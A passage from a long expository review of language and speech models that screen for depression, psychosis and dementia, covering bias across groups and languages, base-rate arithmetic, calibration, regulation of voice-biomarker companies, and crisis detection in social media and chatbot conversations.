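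Transfer between tasks looks more promising, at least for individual markers. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* compared 104 Japanese patients with 101 healthy people in free conversation, storytelling and picture description. The groups differed across tasks in adverbs, case particles and the similarity of word meanings. Case particles are short Japanese words that mark a noun's role in the sentence. English mostly uses word order and prepositions instead, so this marker could be of no use in English even if it held for every task in Japanese.

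### Differences between groups

Frequent use of "I", the best-known verbal sign of depression, has a similar limitation in Korean and Chinese, whose speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" words and the severity of depression in Korean patients, and *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that these words contributed little to its model.

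Frequent use of "I" can also fail as a sign of depression among speakers of the same language. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 English speakers in the United States, half of them Black and half White, matched for age and gender. White participants with higher scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, used "I" more, but Black participants used it at about the same rate whatever their score. Five themes, including worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression only in the White group.

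The researchers then trained separate models on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text. The table shows the correlation between actual PHQ-9 scores and those predicted from word and topic features.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.392 means that the model explains about 15 percent of the variation in scores, while 0.132 means less than 2 percent. Training on posts by Black users made no difference, which suggests that the lack of such posts in the first model's training data was not the only problem. More training data might have helped, but the same amount produced a much better result in the White group.

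Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the markers may be missing because Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations. He adds that newer language models, trained on a wider range of writing, might detect signs that older ones missed.

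Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, one labelled DAIC-WOZ interview as an example and asked it to classify others. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. A smaller model that they had trained on the interviews scored 0.71, 0.50 and 0.75 for the same groups, respectively.

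The results fit De Freitas's argument, but only 9 African American and 3 Hispanic participants were depressed. The researchers report statistically significant differences, but their tests compare 20 repeated runs on the same people. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is but give little evidence of how it would perform on other people from these groups.

Their measure of fairness is 1 minus the difference in sensitivity between two groups, so a model that flags everybody gets a perfect score. One method of making the trained model fairer raised this measure to at least 0.98 for race by finding nearly all the depressed people in every group while flagging about 85 percent of the healthy ones. A fairness study needs to compare false alarms as well as missed cases.

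*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* used speech from English, Spanish and Dutch studies of depression, and found that balancing the data by age notably changed how well the models performed.

### Errors in the transcript

Some differences between groups may arise during transcription, before the depression or dementia model processes any words. Speech recognisers from Apple, Amazon and Google make more errors on average with Black speakers than with White speakers, according to *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*. A recogniser trained on English made more errors with Scottish speakers than with Americans or New Zealanders, and second-language accents can also raise the error rate.

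Speech recognition errors can look like symptoms. If a recogniser drops words, the speaker appears to say less. If it writes "the bank charges high interest" as "the tank charges high interest", the sentence fits less well with those around it, and the speech appears less coherent. Errors can also hide an illness. According to *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI*, transcription can lose the repetitions and silent pauses that indicate dementia, and Arabic's many dialects make the problem worse.

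A speech recogniser that works well on young adults may also do worse on older voices, so developers of dementia tests need to check it on older people of varied backgrounds. In *Advances in automated speech transcription during cognitive testing*, Woods, Blank and colleagues (2025) compared seven recognisers on people with an average age of 60.5, just over half of whom were not White.

*Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* notes that existing paper tests often misclassify healthy people as impaired if they belong to an ethnic minority or speak English as an additional language. An automated test could therefore be less accurate for these groups than for others and still be an improvement on paper tests, but researchers would have to give both tests to the same people to find out.

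### Local adjustment and larger models

A clinic can adapt a model to its own patients, sometimes with very little data. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech*, Tamm, Vandenberghe and Van hamme (2023) trained a dementia model on 228 English recordings, adapted it with eight Greek ones and reached 82.6 percent accuracy in Greek.

Changing only the threshold achieves less, because it doesn't change how the model ranks people. The Chinese text model, for example, had an AUC of 0.672 on MODMA. If its scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.62. That would be better than giving everyone the same answer, but still poor for a depression test. Retraining on local data can change the ranking, but it didn't help with Black Facebook users.

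Another response is to use larger models trained on more languages, but size alone doesn't guarantee better transfer. Pattanayak and colleagues compared two versions of a speech network trained on English. The larger one did better on English speakers but much worse on the ten Mandarin speakers. They call this result robust, but their confidence intervals are so narrow that the researchers must have treated thousands of short, overlapping clips as independent. In a test on all 52 Mandarin speakers, the larger version did better with two classifiers and worse with the other two.

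There is more reason to expect general language models to work in new settings, because they don't have to learn what depression looks like from one small dataset. *MLlm-DR* (2025) describes a model trained on Chinese interviews and tested on English ones, with translation between the languages. Its F1 was 0.68, the same as that of Llama 3 8B, a small language model without such training. Its average error in predicting severity was only slightly lower (4.04 points versus 4.23), so training on the Chinese interviews added little.

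The language model that scored psychiatric symptoms from structured interviews did almost as well in other languages as in English. Those interviews ask about symptoms directly, and a statement such as "I can't sleep" keeps its meaning in translation. There is much less evidence that larger models can detect unstated signs, such as pauses or a flat voice, across languages. Even for stated symptoms, the threshold needs checking, because sensitivity in the psychosis-risk interviews varied between sites.

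A clinic that wants to use any of these models needs labelled recordings of its own patients, some to set the threshold and others to test the model at that threshold. If the test group included 100 patients with the condition, the clinic could measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within about 8 percentage points. It would need another 100 such patients for each additional language or group it wants to check separately.

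## Whether a prediction would help a patient

A model that is as accurate in a clinic as it was in the published study may still not help the patients there. It helps only if its flags are right often enough among the people tested, the flags give the clinician new information, the clinician acts on them, and the benefit outweighs the harm from wrong results. An accuracy study can show at most that the flags are right often enough.

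### How often a flag is right

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 adults for depression using a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. Ishikawa and Duke cite a World Health Organization estimate that 5.7 percent of adults have depression, which would be 570 of these people. The model would flag 456 of them, but it would also flag 1,886 of the 9,430 people without depression, so only about one in five flagged people would have it. In a study where half the participants are depressed, four in five people flagged by the same model would have depression.

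A flag multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by a fixed amount:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

A positive prediction from this model multiplies the odds of depression by 4, which raises the probability from 5.7 to 19 percent. The prediction is informative but far from a diagnosis.

The table applies the same model to 10,000 people in four settings. The base rates for the last three come from studies of psychosis and dementia described earlier.

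| People tested | Share with the condition | Correct flags | False alarms | Cases missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general (depression now) | 5.7% | 456 | 1,886 | 114 | 19% |
| High-risk group in Singapore (psychosis within two years) | 9.8% | 784 | 1,804 | 196 | 30% |
| Memory clinic in Barcelona (from mild impairment to dementia in about a year and a half) | 22% | 1,760 | 1,560 | 440 | 53% |
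| High-risk groups, lower published estimate (psychosis within three years) | 29% | 2,320 | 1,420 | 580 | 62% |

The table uses the same accuracy for every group, which overstates accuracy in the last three. Everyone in those groups already has symptoms, so future cases are harder to identify, and no speech model has reliably forecast psychosis with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80.

How often a model's flags are right depends heavily on the share of people interviewed who meet the criteria for high risk. Zhu and colleagues had language models score psychosis-risk interviews. About 63 percent of the visits met the criteria, and 79 percent of the best model's flags were right. If only one in ten people interviewed met the criteria, about 20 percent of the flags would be right.

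### Probabilities a clinician can trust

Many models produce a probability as well as a flag. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, of the people it gives a 20 percent chance of depression, about 20 percent are depressed. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people.

Calibration matters because different actions make sense at different levels of risk. A clinician might ask a few more questions if the predicted risk is 10 percent but want much more certainty before prescribing a drug.

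A change in base rate is enough to spoil it. If a model learned from a group with base rate $\pi_0$ and a clinic has base rate $\pi_1$, the clinic can correct each prediction:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people gives a patient an 80 percent chance of depression. Correcting for how common depression is among adults in general lowers that chance to 19 percent.

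This correction assumes that depressed people get the same range of scores in both places, and that healthy people do too. A new microphone or a different speech task can break that assumption. The clinic then needs labelled patients of its own to fit a correction such as

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The constant $a$ moves all the predictions up or down. An overfitted model usually makes predictions that are too extreme, and a value of $b$ below 1 pulls them back towards the middle.

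A clinic can check predicted risks by grouping patients with similar predictions and counting how many in each group have the condition. This takes many patients, because in a group of 100 with a true risk of 20 percent, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 12 to 28 cases.

### What a questionnaire would already show

A model trained to reproduce PHQ-8 scores can hardly do better than asking the eight questions. The researchers who tested Kintsugi's voice tool called it "effective compared with the PHQ-9 at a cutoff score of 10" (quoted in Medical Economics, 2025). But they judged the tool against the PHQ-9, so it could at best have matched the questionnaire.

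In principle, a model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random errors in questionnaire answers tend to cancel out over thousands of training cases, so the model may learn the underlying pattern. To show this, researchers would have to compare both the model and the questionnaire with a better measure, such as a diagnostic interview. The *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is designed to compare the voice tool with such interviews in up to 500 adults. If the participants also fill in the PHQ-9 questionnaire, the study could show what voice analysis adds to it.

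How much a voice model adds to a questionnaire depends heavily on whether the two make the same errors. Suppose the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 and someone from the general population scores above the cutoff. The chance that they are depressed is then about 26 percent. If a voice model with 0.80 for both measures also flags them, and its errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, the chance rises to 58 percent. If the model only reproduces the questionnaire's result, the chance stays at 26 percent.

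The tests of added value described earlier are discouraging. Adding cancer patients' emails to their medical records did not improve a forecast of depression, and language added little to a forecast based on children's demographics and rated stress. But neither study compared language with a depression questionnaire.

Supporters of voice tools reply that most patients never get a questionnaire. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* cites an estimate that doctors screen 4 percent of primary care patients for depression. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for a US regulator, the company Kintsugi argues that a tool would increase useful screening 15-fold even if it gave no answer for 35 percent of patients.

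The 15-fold figure compares a tool used on everybody with a questionnaire that hardly anybody receives. A clinic that can record every patient can probably also send every patient the eight questions. The figure also includes incorrect results. If the tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 when it gave a result, then among 10,000 adults it would identify about 278 of the 570 who were depressed and wrongly flag about 1,530 who were not.

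Speech has a clearer advantage for people who can't read a questionnaire or find it hard to complete. But someone who declines to discuss their mood may not want software to infer it either. Kintsugi describes its software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". CHAI's *Canary Speech Vocal Biomarker Model* describes a tool for mild cognitive impairment with a more open procedure, in which the clinician gets consent before the software analyses 40 seconds of speech.

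Asking for a recording can also put people off. According to Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023), the company Limbic decided against analysing speech because it worried that enabling microphones would be a hassle and that people would be reluctant to have sensitive thoughts recorded.

The case for prediction is stronger for frequent monitoring, because people may tire of answering the same questions every week. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, says in *Voice biomarkers* that depressed patients need close monitoring once treatment starts and that services lack the resources for it. Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*, cite a study of people without cognitive impairment in which more than 90 percent kept to a schedule of tablet recordings over several days. It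 is less clear whether people with depression would keep this up for months.

Karlin and colleagues tested a depression tool on telephone care calls in which the case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions themselves. Telephone care also seems a natural use for such a tool, since the patient is already talking. Replacing the questions with the tool would save the case managers time but would lose some accuracy.

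A tool that saves time can be worthwhile even if it tells the clinician nothing new. Zhu and colleagues report that, of the people who later develop psychosis, services identify only 5 to 14 percent during the high-risk stage, partly because the assessment needs specially trained staff. Two experts rated severity using only the best model's summaries of a sample of interview sections, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 with the original researchers' ratings. None of those summaries left out a safety concern that the interviewee had raised. A busy service might use such summaries to check ratings quickly, although someone would still have to conduct the interview.

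### Whether the result changes care

A correct flag helps only if the patient gets better care because of it. Suppose clinicians already know about half of the 456 depressed people whom the model correctly flags, and half of the rest accept an assessment and start treatment. Then 114 people start treatment because of the model. If one in five of them recovers because of the treatment, screening 10,000 adults produces about 23 extra recoveries. If clinicians had known about none of the 456 and all of them had started treatment, it would produce about 91. These shares are invented, and a trial would have to measure each of them.

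Published evidence rarely shows whether a prediction helps patients. Kintsugi reports in its slides that its tool improved early detection and patients' adherence to care plans at Dreavita, a mental health platform, and brought a 19-fold return on investment. The slides give no comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened without the tool. The company's registered pilot study measures agreement with a diagnosis and has a single group of patients, so it can't show an effect on care either. For dementia, Saunders and colleagues state that there are no large-scale studies of speech as a cognitive assessment in public health.

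Data on patient outcomes are scarce for medical AI in general. Of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*).

In a randomised trial, researchers could record every patient and run the model on all of them, but show the results to only half of the clinicians. They would then compare how many patients in each half started treatment and how they were doing six months later. The trial would have to be large, because even 91 extra recoveries among 10,000 people is a difference of less than one percentage point. Randomising only the patients the model flags would make the difference easier to detect, but it would not measure the harm to people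 the model wrongly clears.

According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told a November 2025 meeting that those who pay for care, such as insurers, also look for evidence of measurable outcomes and lower costs, including evidence from everyday use.

Clinicians may also ignore the results. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum, who spoke about the concerns of patients and clinicians, noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Clinicians would have some reason to ignore them if four in five were wrong. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) describes voice analysis as "not yet ready for use in practice".

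Saunders and colleagues describe the obstacles for dementia tools in seven countries. They draw on their own experience rather than a survey of clinicians, but the details are useful:

| Country | Obstacle or opportunity |
|---|---|
| Greece | Family doctors lack awareness and training, and specialists work mainly in Athens and Thessaloniki |
| Colombia | Rural clinicians don't know the tools, connections are poor, and background noise spoils recordings |
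| United States | Clinicians are unfamiliar with the technology and see little benefit where patients can't get drugs that slow the disease |
| United Kingdom | Training has to fit into busy clinics, and couples who share an email address can confuse the software |
| Taiwan | Online scams have made people wary, and many prefer to see a doctor in person |
| Brazil | Underserved groups are more open to local services than to remote care |
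| Ghana | Software for local languages is incomplete, but some people object to blood tests and may prefer speech tests |

Across these countries, clinicians struggle to interpret an individual patient's score, partly because researchers have not established normal ranges. The recordings may also be unreliable. Some participants gave up after repeated trouble with the software, and others asked their grandchildren to take the test for them.

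A German project tried to simplify the technology by using an ordinary phone call. *Phonebots listen out for Alzheimer’s* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that Stefanie Köhler found the speech-based phone service, called Mili, usable, but that does not show whether callers receive better care. Köhler also concluded that meaningful consent, privacy, fairness and human support must remain central.

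### Benefits and harms

Let $B$ be the benefit of a correct flag and $H$ the harm of a false alarm. Leaving aside missed cases, screening the 10,000 adults is worthwhile if

$$456B > 1886H$$

so a correct flag has to do at least 4.1 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. If only 114 of the correctly flagged people benefit, the ratio rises to 16.5.

The harm of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. One extra question about mood does little harm. If every flag leads to a 20-minute assessment, the false alarms alone take up about 630 hours that clinicians can't spend with other patients. If a clinician skips the assessment and prescribes an antidepressant, a healthy person risks side effects for no benefit, and someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder may become manic.

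A wrong forecast of dementia could do harm that is harder to undo, such as making someone give up work or worry for years about a decline that never comes. Saunders and colleagues cite evidence that people fear stigma and discrimination if others learn the results of their Alzheimer's tests. They know of no precedent for insurers getting access to speech data, but they say how much people would have to disclose is a grey area. In Taiwan they found that models trained on limited Mandarin data may produce many false positives in the wider population, which could harm many people.

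These worries don't justify withholding every result. Saunders and colleagues also report that older people in Colombia and Brazil want to know about their brain health, and a poor score sometimes reveals a treatable problem. The case for telling people is stronger when a clinic can confirm the result quickly and offer help.

Some groups may get more false alarms than others. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the best model gave qualifying scores to interview sections from non-binary participants 18 percentage points more often than to sections from men. Real differences in symptoms may explain much of this gap. The model's false-alarm rate was about 6 points higher for non-binary participants, but the uncertainty range included zero.

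A false negative does harm if it stops a clinician from looking further. Suppose a doctor thinks an exhausted, tearful patient has a 40 percent chance of depression. A negative result from the invented model should lower that to 14 percent. A doctor who treats the result as proof that the patient isn't depressed will miss some patients who would have been diagnosed without the tool. At the FDA meeting, Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated results.

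Accuracy studies seldom follow people after a wrong result, so the resulting harms are largely unmeasured. In the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee recommends counting false negatives and adverse events in trials of mental health AI, and recruiting participants who resemble real patients. The committee was discussing a hypothetical therapy chatbot, but its advice applies equally to a tool that predicts illness.

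Responsibility for wrong results is also unsettled. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the meeting that liability usually falls on those who deploy a system rather than on its developers. This gives clinics another reason to hesitate before using one.

### Regulators and companies

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health uses, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency has not reviewed.

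The statement seems to conflict with FDA's own list. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article on an app maker's website, counts six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the list, and FDA had authorised five of them before the meeting. The same FDA document includes autism in its definition of mental illness. The autism aids are meant to support a clinician's diagnosis, and none is a chatbot.

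One of them, Cognoa's autism aid, also suggests that FDA will accept a tool that often gives no result. In its main study, the software gave no result for 68 percent of 425 children. For the rest, its sensitivity was 98 percent and its specificity 79 percent. Kintsugi's failure to give a result in 35 percent of cases was therefore not necessarily disqualifying.

Whether the FDA regulates a product depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Moen explains that under guidance from January 2026, software can count as a wellness product if its maker claims it helps people manage stress, but not if the maker claims it diagnoses a disorder. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a medical device. Some software for clinicians is exempt if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A language model that lists a patient's stated symptoms would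 probably come closer to meeting that condition than a voice model whose score nobody can explain.

In November 2025, the advisory committee was wary of letting software diagnose depression without a clinician. It said diagnosis would require ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicide risk, which it thought AI systems could not yet do reliably. It wanted extensive randomised trials before any such product went on sale. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that FDA had published no guidance in response by late September 2026. By then, FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 but still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

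Regulators can authorise forecasting software. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for BrainSee* covers a product that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will get worse. BrainSee does not use speech, and FDA says clinicians should use it only alongside other evidence.

Company announcements can make a product's regulatory status sound stronger than it is. In 2022, Aural Analytics announced FDA "registration" for Speech Vitals, a speech-based aid to cognitive assessment, but registration is not clearance. The product's entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *Speech Vitals* (2022), lists it in an exempt class, which generally means that a company can sell a product without FDA reviewing it first. The entry now lists it as not in commercial distribution.

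A medical product needs a CE mark to be sold in Europe. The mark indicates that the product meets the relevant safety and performance rules, but it doesn't show that using the product improves patients' health. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology describes a cognitive testing app from ki:elements as ready for sale with CE certification. SPRIND reports that another German company, PeakProfiling, was expecting medical device status for its voice technology.

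Getting a voice tool authorised in the United States can take years. Kintsugi, which went further towards authorisation there than most voice companies, had four one-hour meetings with FDA between 2022 and 2025 about its application through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. It also ran a study comparing its tool with diagnostic interviews. In its slides, the company argued that even a perfect model would look imperfect because clinicians disagree, and cited a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5 interview. But that figure is for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, which tested ordinary clinical interviews rather than the more structured SCID.

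According to AI Directory, Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business after failing to get FDA clearance in time. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the company's founder, Chang, writes that it had spent $30 million and blames timing, luck and a "distressed market". Chang also writes that Kintsugi "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could suggest that it had received clearance.

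Kintsugi's closure is weak evidence against its technology, since a company can run out of money while a regulator is still considering a good product. Kintsugi released its models to the public, so outside researchers can now test them, as Wiley and colleagues did with recordings of pregnant women.

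## Social media posts and chatbot conversations

Patients in a clinic usually know they are being assessed, but people who post on social media or ask a chatbot for advice are writing for other reasons. Researchers can cheaply collect years of this text, including text from before an illness began. But people choose what to write about, and unless researchers ask for their consent, they haven't agreed to be assessed.

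### Twitter and Facebook

For *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues paid online workers 90 cents each to fill in a depression questionnaire and, if willing, share a public Twitter account. Of the 476 people in the final sample, 171 scored above the cutoff for depression. The researchers collected those 171 people's tweets from the year before each person said their depression began, and the other 305 people's tweets from the year before the survey.

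The depressed group posted less, replied to others less and used "I" more. A classifier that combined such measures had an accuracy of about 70 percent, compared with 64 percent for labelling everyone as not depressed. Its positive predictive value was 0.74 and its sensitivity 0.63, but with 171 depressed people and 305 others, those values would give an accuracy of about 79 percent. They would give about 70 percent if the groups were equal in size, but labelling everyone as not depressed would then be 50 percent accurate, so it is unclear how much the classifier improved on that baseline.

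The forecast also depends on people's memory of when they became depressed. If someone was ill for weeks before noticing, some of the tweets counted as coming before the depression would have been written during it.

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, asked patients in an American emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They used billing codes in the medical records to label patients as depressed. Of the 683 patients in the analysis, 114 had a code for depression. The researchers matched each of them with about five patients who had no such code, and used only posts from before the date of the first code.

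| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and topics in all earlier posts | 0.69 |
| Posts from the last six months | 0.72 |
| Posts from three to nine months before | 0.62 |
| Length and frequency of posts | 0.59 |
| Demographics | 0.57 |
| Time of posting | 0.54 |

The second and third rows cover only the 307 people who had posted regularly enough. A diagnostic code shows when a doctor recorded depression, which may be long after it began. The model may therefore have detected existing depression that doctors had missed, which would still be useful, rather than forecast future depression.

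Eichstaedt and colleagues say that their model roughly matches screening questionnaires. The evidence is indirect, because the questionnaire figures come from another study, of 1,551 older adults, which tested billing codes against questionnaires. Eichstaedt and colleagues reversed the comparison and treated the codes as correct, so when a questionnaire detected depression that no doctor had coded, the result counted as an error by the questionnaire.

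The topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis was hospitals, pain and surgery, slightly ahead of the use of "I". People with depression visit emergency departments more often, so the association is real, but posts on this topic could equally indicate poor physical health. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* found that, among 999 patients, adding Facebook language to demographics improved prediction for 18 of 21 categories of disease. The language predicted diabetes, depression and psychosis particularly well. Posts seem to contain a good deal of information about health in general.

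Few researchers have used clinical labels since. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, a 2026 review, found that 104 studies, about three quarters of those it covered, labelled people by forum, keyword, hashtag or self-description. Seven used questionnaires and only six used clinical or service records. One exception outside depression is *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020), a study of 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 people. It compared patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, patients with mood disorders and healthy volunteers, using material from up to 18 months before a first hospital stay. The study included both groups of patients, so the researchers could test whether a model could tell the illnesses apart.

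Labeling posts by their own content is circular and can produce very high scores. For example, the recent paper *Depression subtype classification from social media posts* reports near-perfect results for postpartum and psychotic depression, and attributes them to giveaway words about childbirth or hallucinations.

### From one platform to another

*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that models trained to detect depression on one platform were substantially less accurate on others. It also identified confounders that can inflate a model's measured performance on the platform it was trained on.

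Platforms differ in who uses them and how people write, but datasets from the same platform can differ too. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes three datasets from Reddit, a site of many separate forums. The datasets cover different forums and periods, and their creators identified depressed users in different ways.

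In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained language models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, using a collection from the data-sharing site Kaggle. The models performed much worse when tested on Reddit comments and tweets. The table leaves out a fourth model that had already been trained on the Reddit data. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

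| | Kaggle | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98–0.99 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Accuracy | 0.93–0.94 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Accuracy of giving every post the commonest label | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

On Reddit, the models were less accurate than labelling every comment normal would have been. The Reddit and Twitter posts were labelled by emotion, and Pall and Yadav converted the emotions into conditions: sadness became depression, fear became anxiety and anger became stress. A sad tweet about a football result would count as depression. Some of the drop in accuracy from the Kaggle posts must come from this change of labels, and some may come from length, since the Kaggle posts averaged 118 words and the other two sets averaged 14 and 19.

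Further training on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.216 on average. This is a large gain from little data, but the models could have been learning the new labels as much as the new platform. Adjusting the models' confidence removed most of the error in their probabilities but left the AUC almost unchanged. To measure the effect of the platform alone, researchers would need the same kind of label, such as a questionnaire score, for people on each platform.

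### ChatGPT histories

Conversations with a chatbot are private, so people might reveal more in them than on Facebook. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these conversations predict depression. The 766 participants, from the United States, Britain and Canada, donated 187,093 conversations and filled in the PHQ-8, on which 195 of them scored 10 or more.

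The higher-scoring group differed from the others in the expected ways. They used "I" and similar words more (31 per thousand words versus 25) and had more of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2 percent versus 9.7 percent). Conversations about mental health also made up more of their use (5.7 percent versus 3.1 percent). These are differences between averages, and the two groups overlapped a great deal.

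The best model had an AUC of only 0.591. It identified about 95 of the 195 people with high scores, but also flagged about 184 of the other 571. Only 34 percent of the people it flagged had high scores, compared with 25 percent of the whole sample. These figures slightly overstate the model's performance because it was the best of nine combinations of text and features. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak to justify silently screening private histories.

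The result may be poor partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than discussing their mental health, so the useful passages are mixed in with emails and computer code. The PHQ-8 also covers only the past two weeks, while many chat histories went back months. The researchers used simple classifiers based on word counts and topics. A current language model that read the relevant conversations in full might do better, particularly if people had described their symptoms.

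ChatGPT's replies also varied with users' scores, so a model given both sides of a conversation could predict the scores from the replies rather than from the users' own language, as models can with the interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ.

### What a crisis detector labels

AI companies already look for signs of crisis in users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, these shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

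These are counts of people who had a certain kind of conversation, and they are a poor measure of how many have a disorder. Someone who describes being followed by aircraft may be psychotic, writing a thriller, or repeating what a relative said. Many people with psychosis will never mention it to a chatbot.

Anthropic runs a small model that scans Claude.ai conversations for suicide and self-harm. It deliberately flags fictional scenarios as well as users' own suicidal thoughts, and the company's protocol also covers users seeking help for somebody else. A diagnostic study would count the fictional cases and those about other people as false positives, but including them is reasonable for a system that shows a helpline number, since a person worried about a friend may need the number too.

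OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging which users were ill, and the company gives no sensitivity or specificity for its detection of psychosis or mania.

If the 0.07 percent is simply the share of users whom the software flagged, then false alarms can't exceed 0.07 percent of users, and specificity must be at least 0.9993. Even with specificity that high, most of the flagged users could be false alarms if the true share were much lower than 0.07 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

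Some warning signs emerge only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time. In the company's multi-conversation tests, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. The test conversations were designed to resemble high-risk situations, so the results don't show how often the system would react to an ordinary user.

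Outsiders find it hard to compare companies' systems. Partnership on AI (2026) says that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, and asks how developers can tell who needs help. A first step toward comparing the systems would be to publish their error rates on a common set of conversations labeled by clinicians.

### The arithmetic of a rare crisis

Suppose that 0.07 percent of a million users, or 700 people, are showing signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 finds 560 of them. If its specificity is 0.99, which would be excellent for any model in the studies of depression, it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,300:

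$$999{,}300 \times 0.01 \approx 9{,}990$$

About one flag in 19 is right. Raising the sensitivity to 1 would add only 140 correct flags, so nearly everything depends on specificity.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 560 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 560 | 999 | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 560 | 100 | 85% |

False alarms also accumulate. If the detector checks everyone each week and its errors are independent from week to week, a user with no symptoms has a 41 percent chance ($1-0.99^{52}$) of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the detector would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and psychiatric nurses.

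Human reviewers can remove many of the false flags. If they confirm 90 percent of the correct flags and reject 95 percent of the false ones, 504 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain. But with 800 million users, the detector with a specificity of 0.99 would send the reviewers more than eight million cases a week. The detector would have to be far more specific for human review to be practical.

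### What a flag can justify

With a specificity of 0.99, there are about 18 false alarms for every correct flag, so flagging is worthwhile only if a correct flag does at least 18 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Showing a helpline banner can plausibly meet that standard, because it may lead someone in danger to call, and a novelist who sees it unnecessarily loses only a few seconds. But people who see the banner too often will stop reading it.

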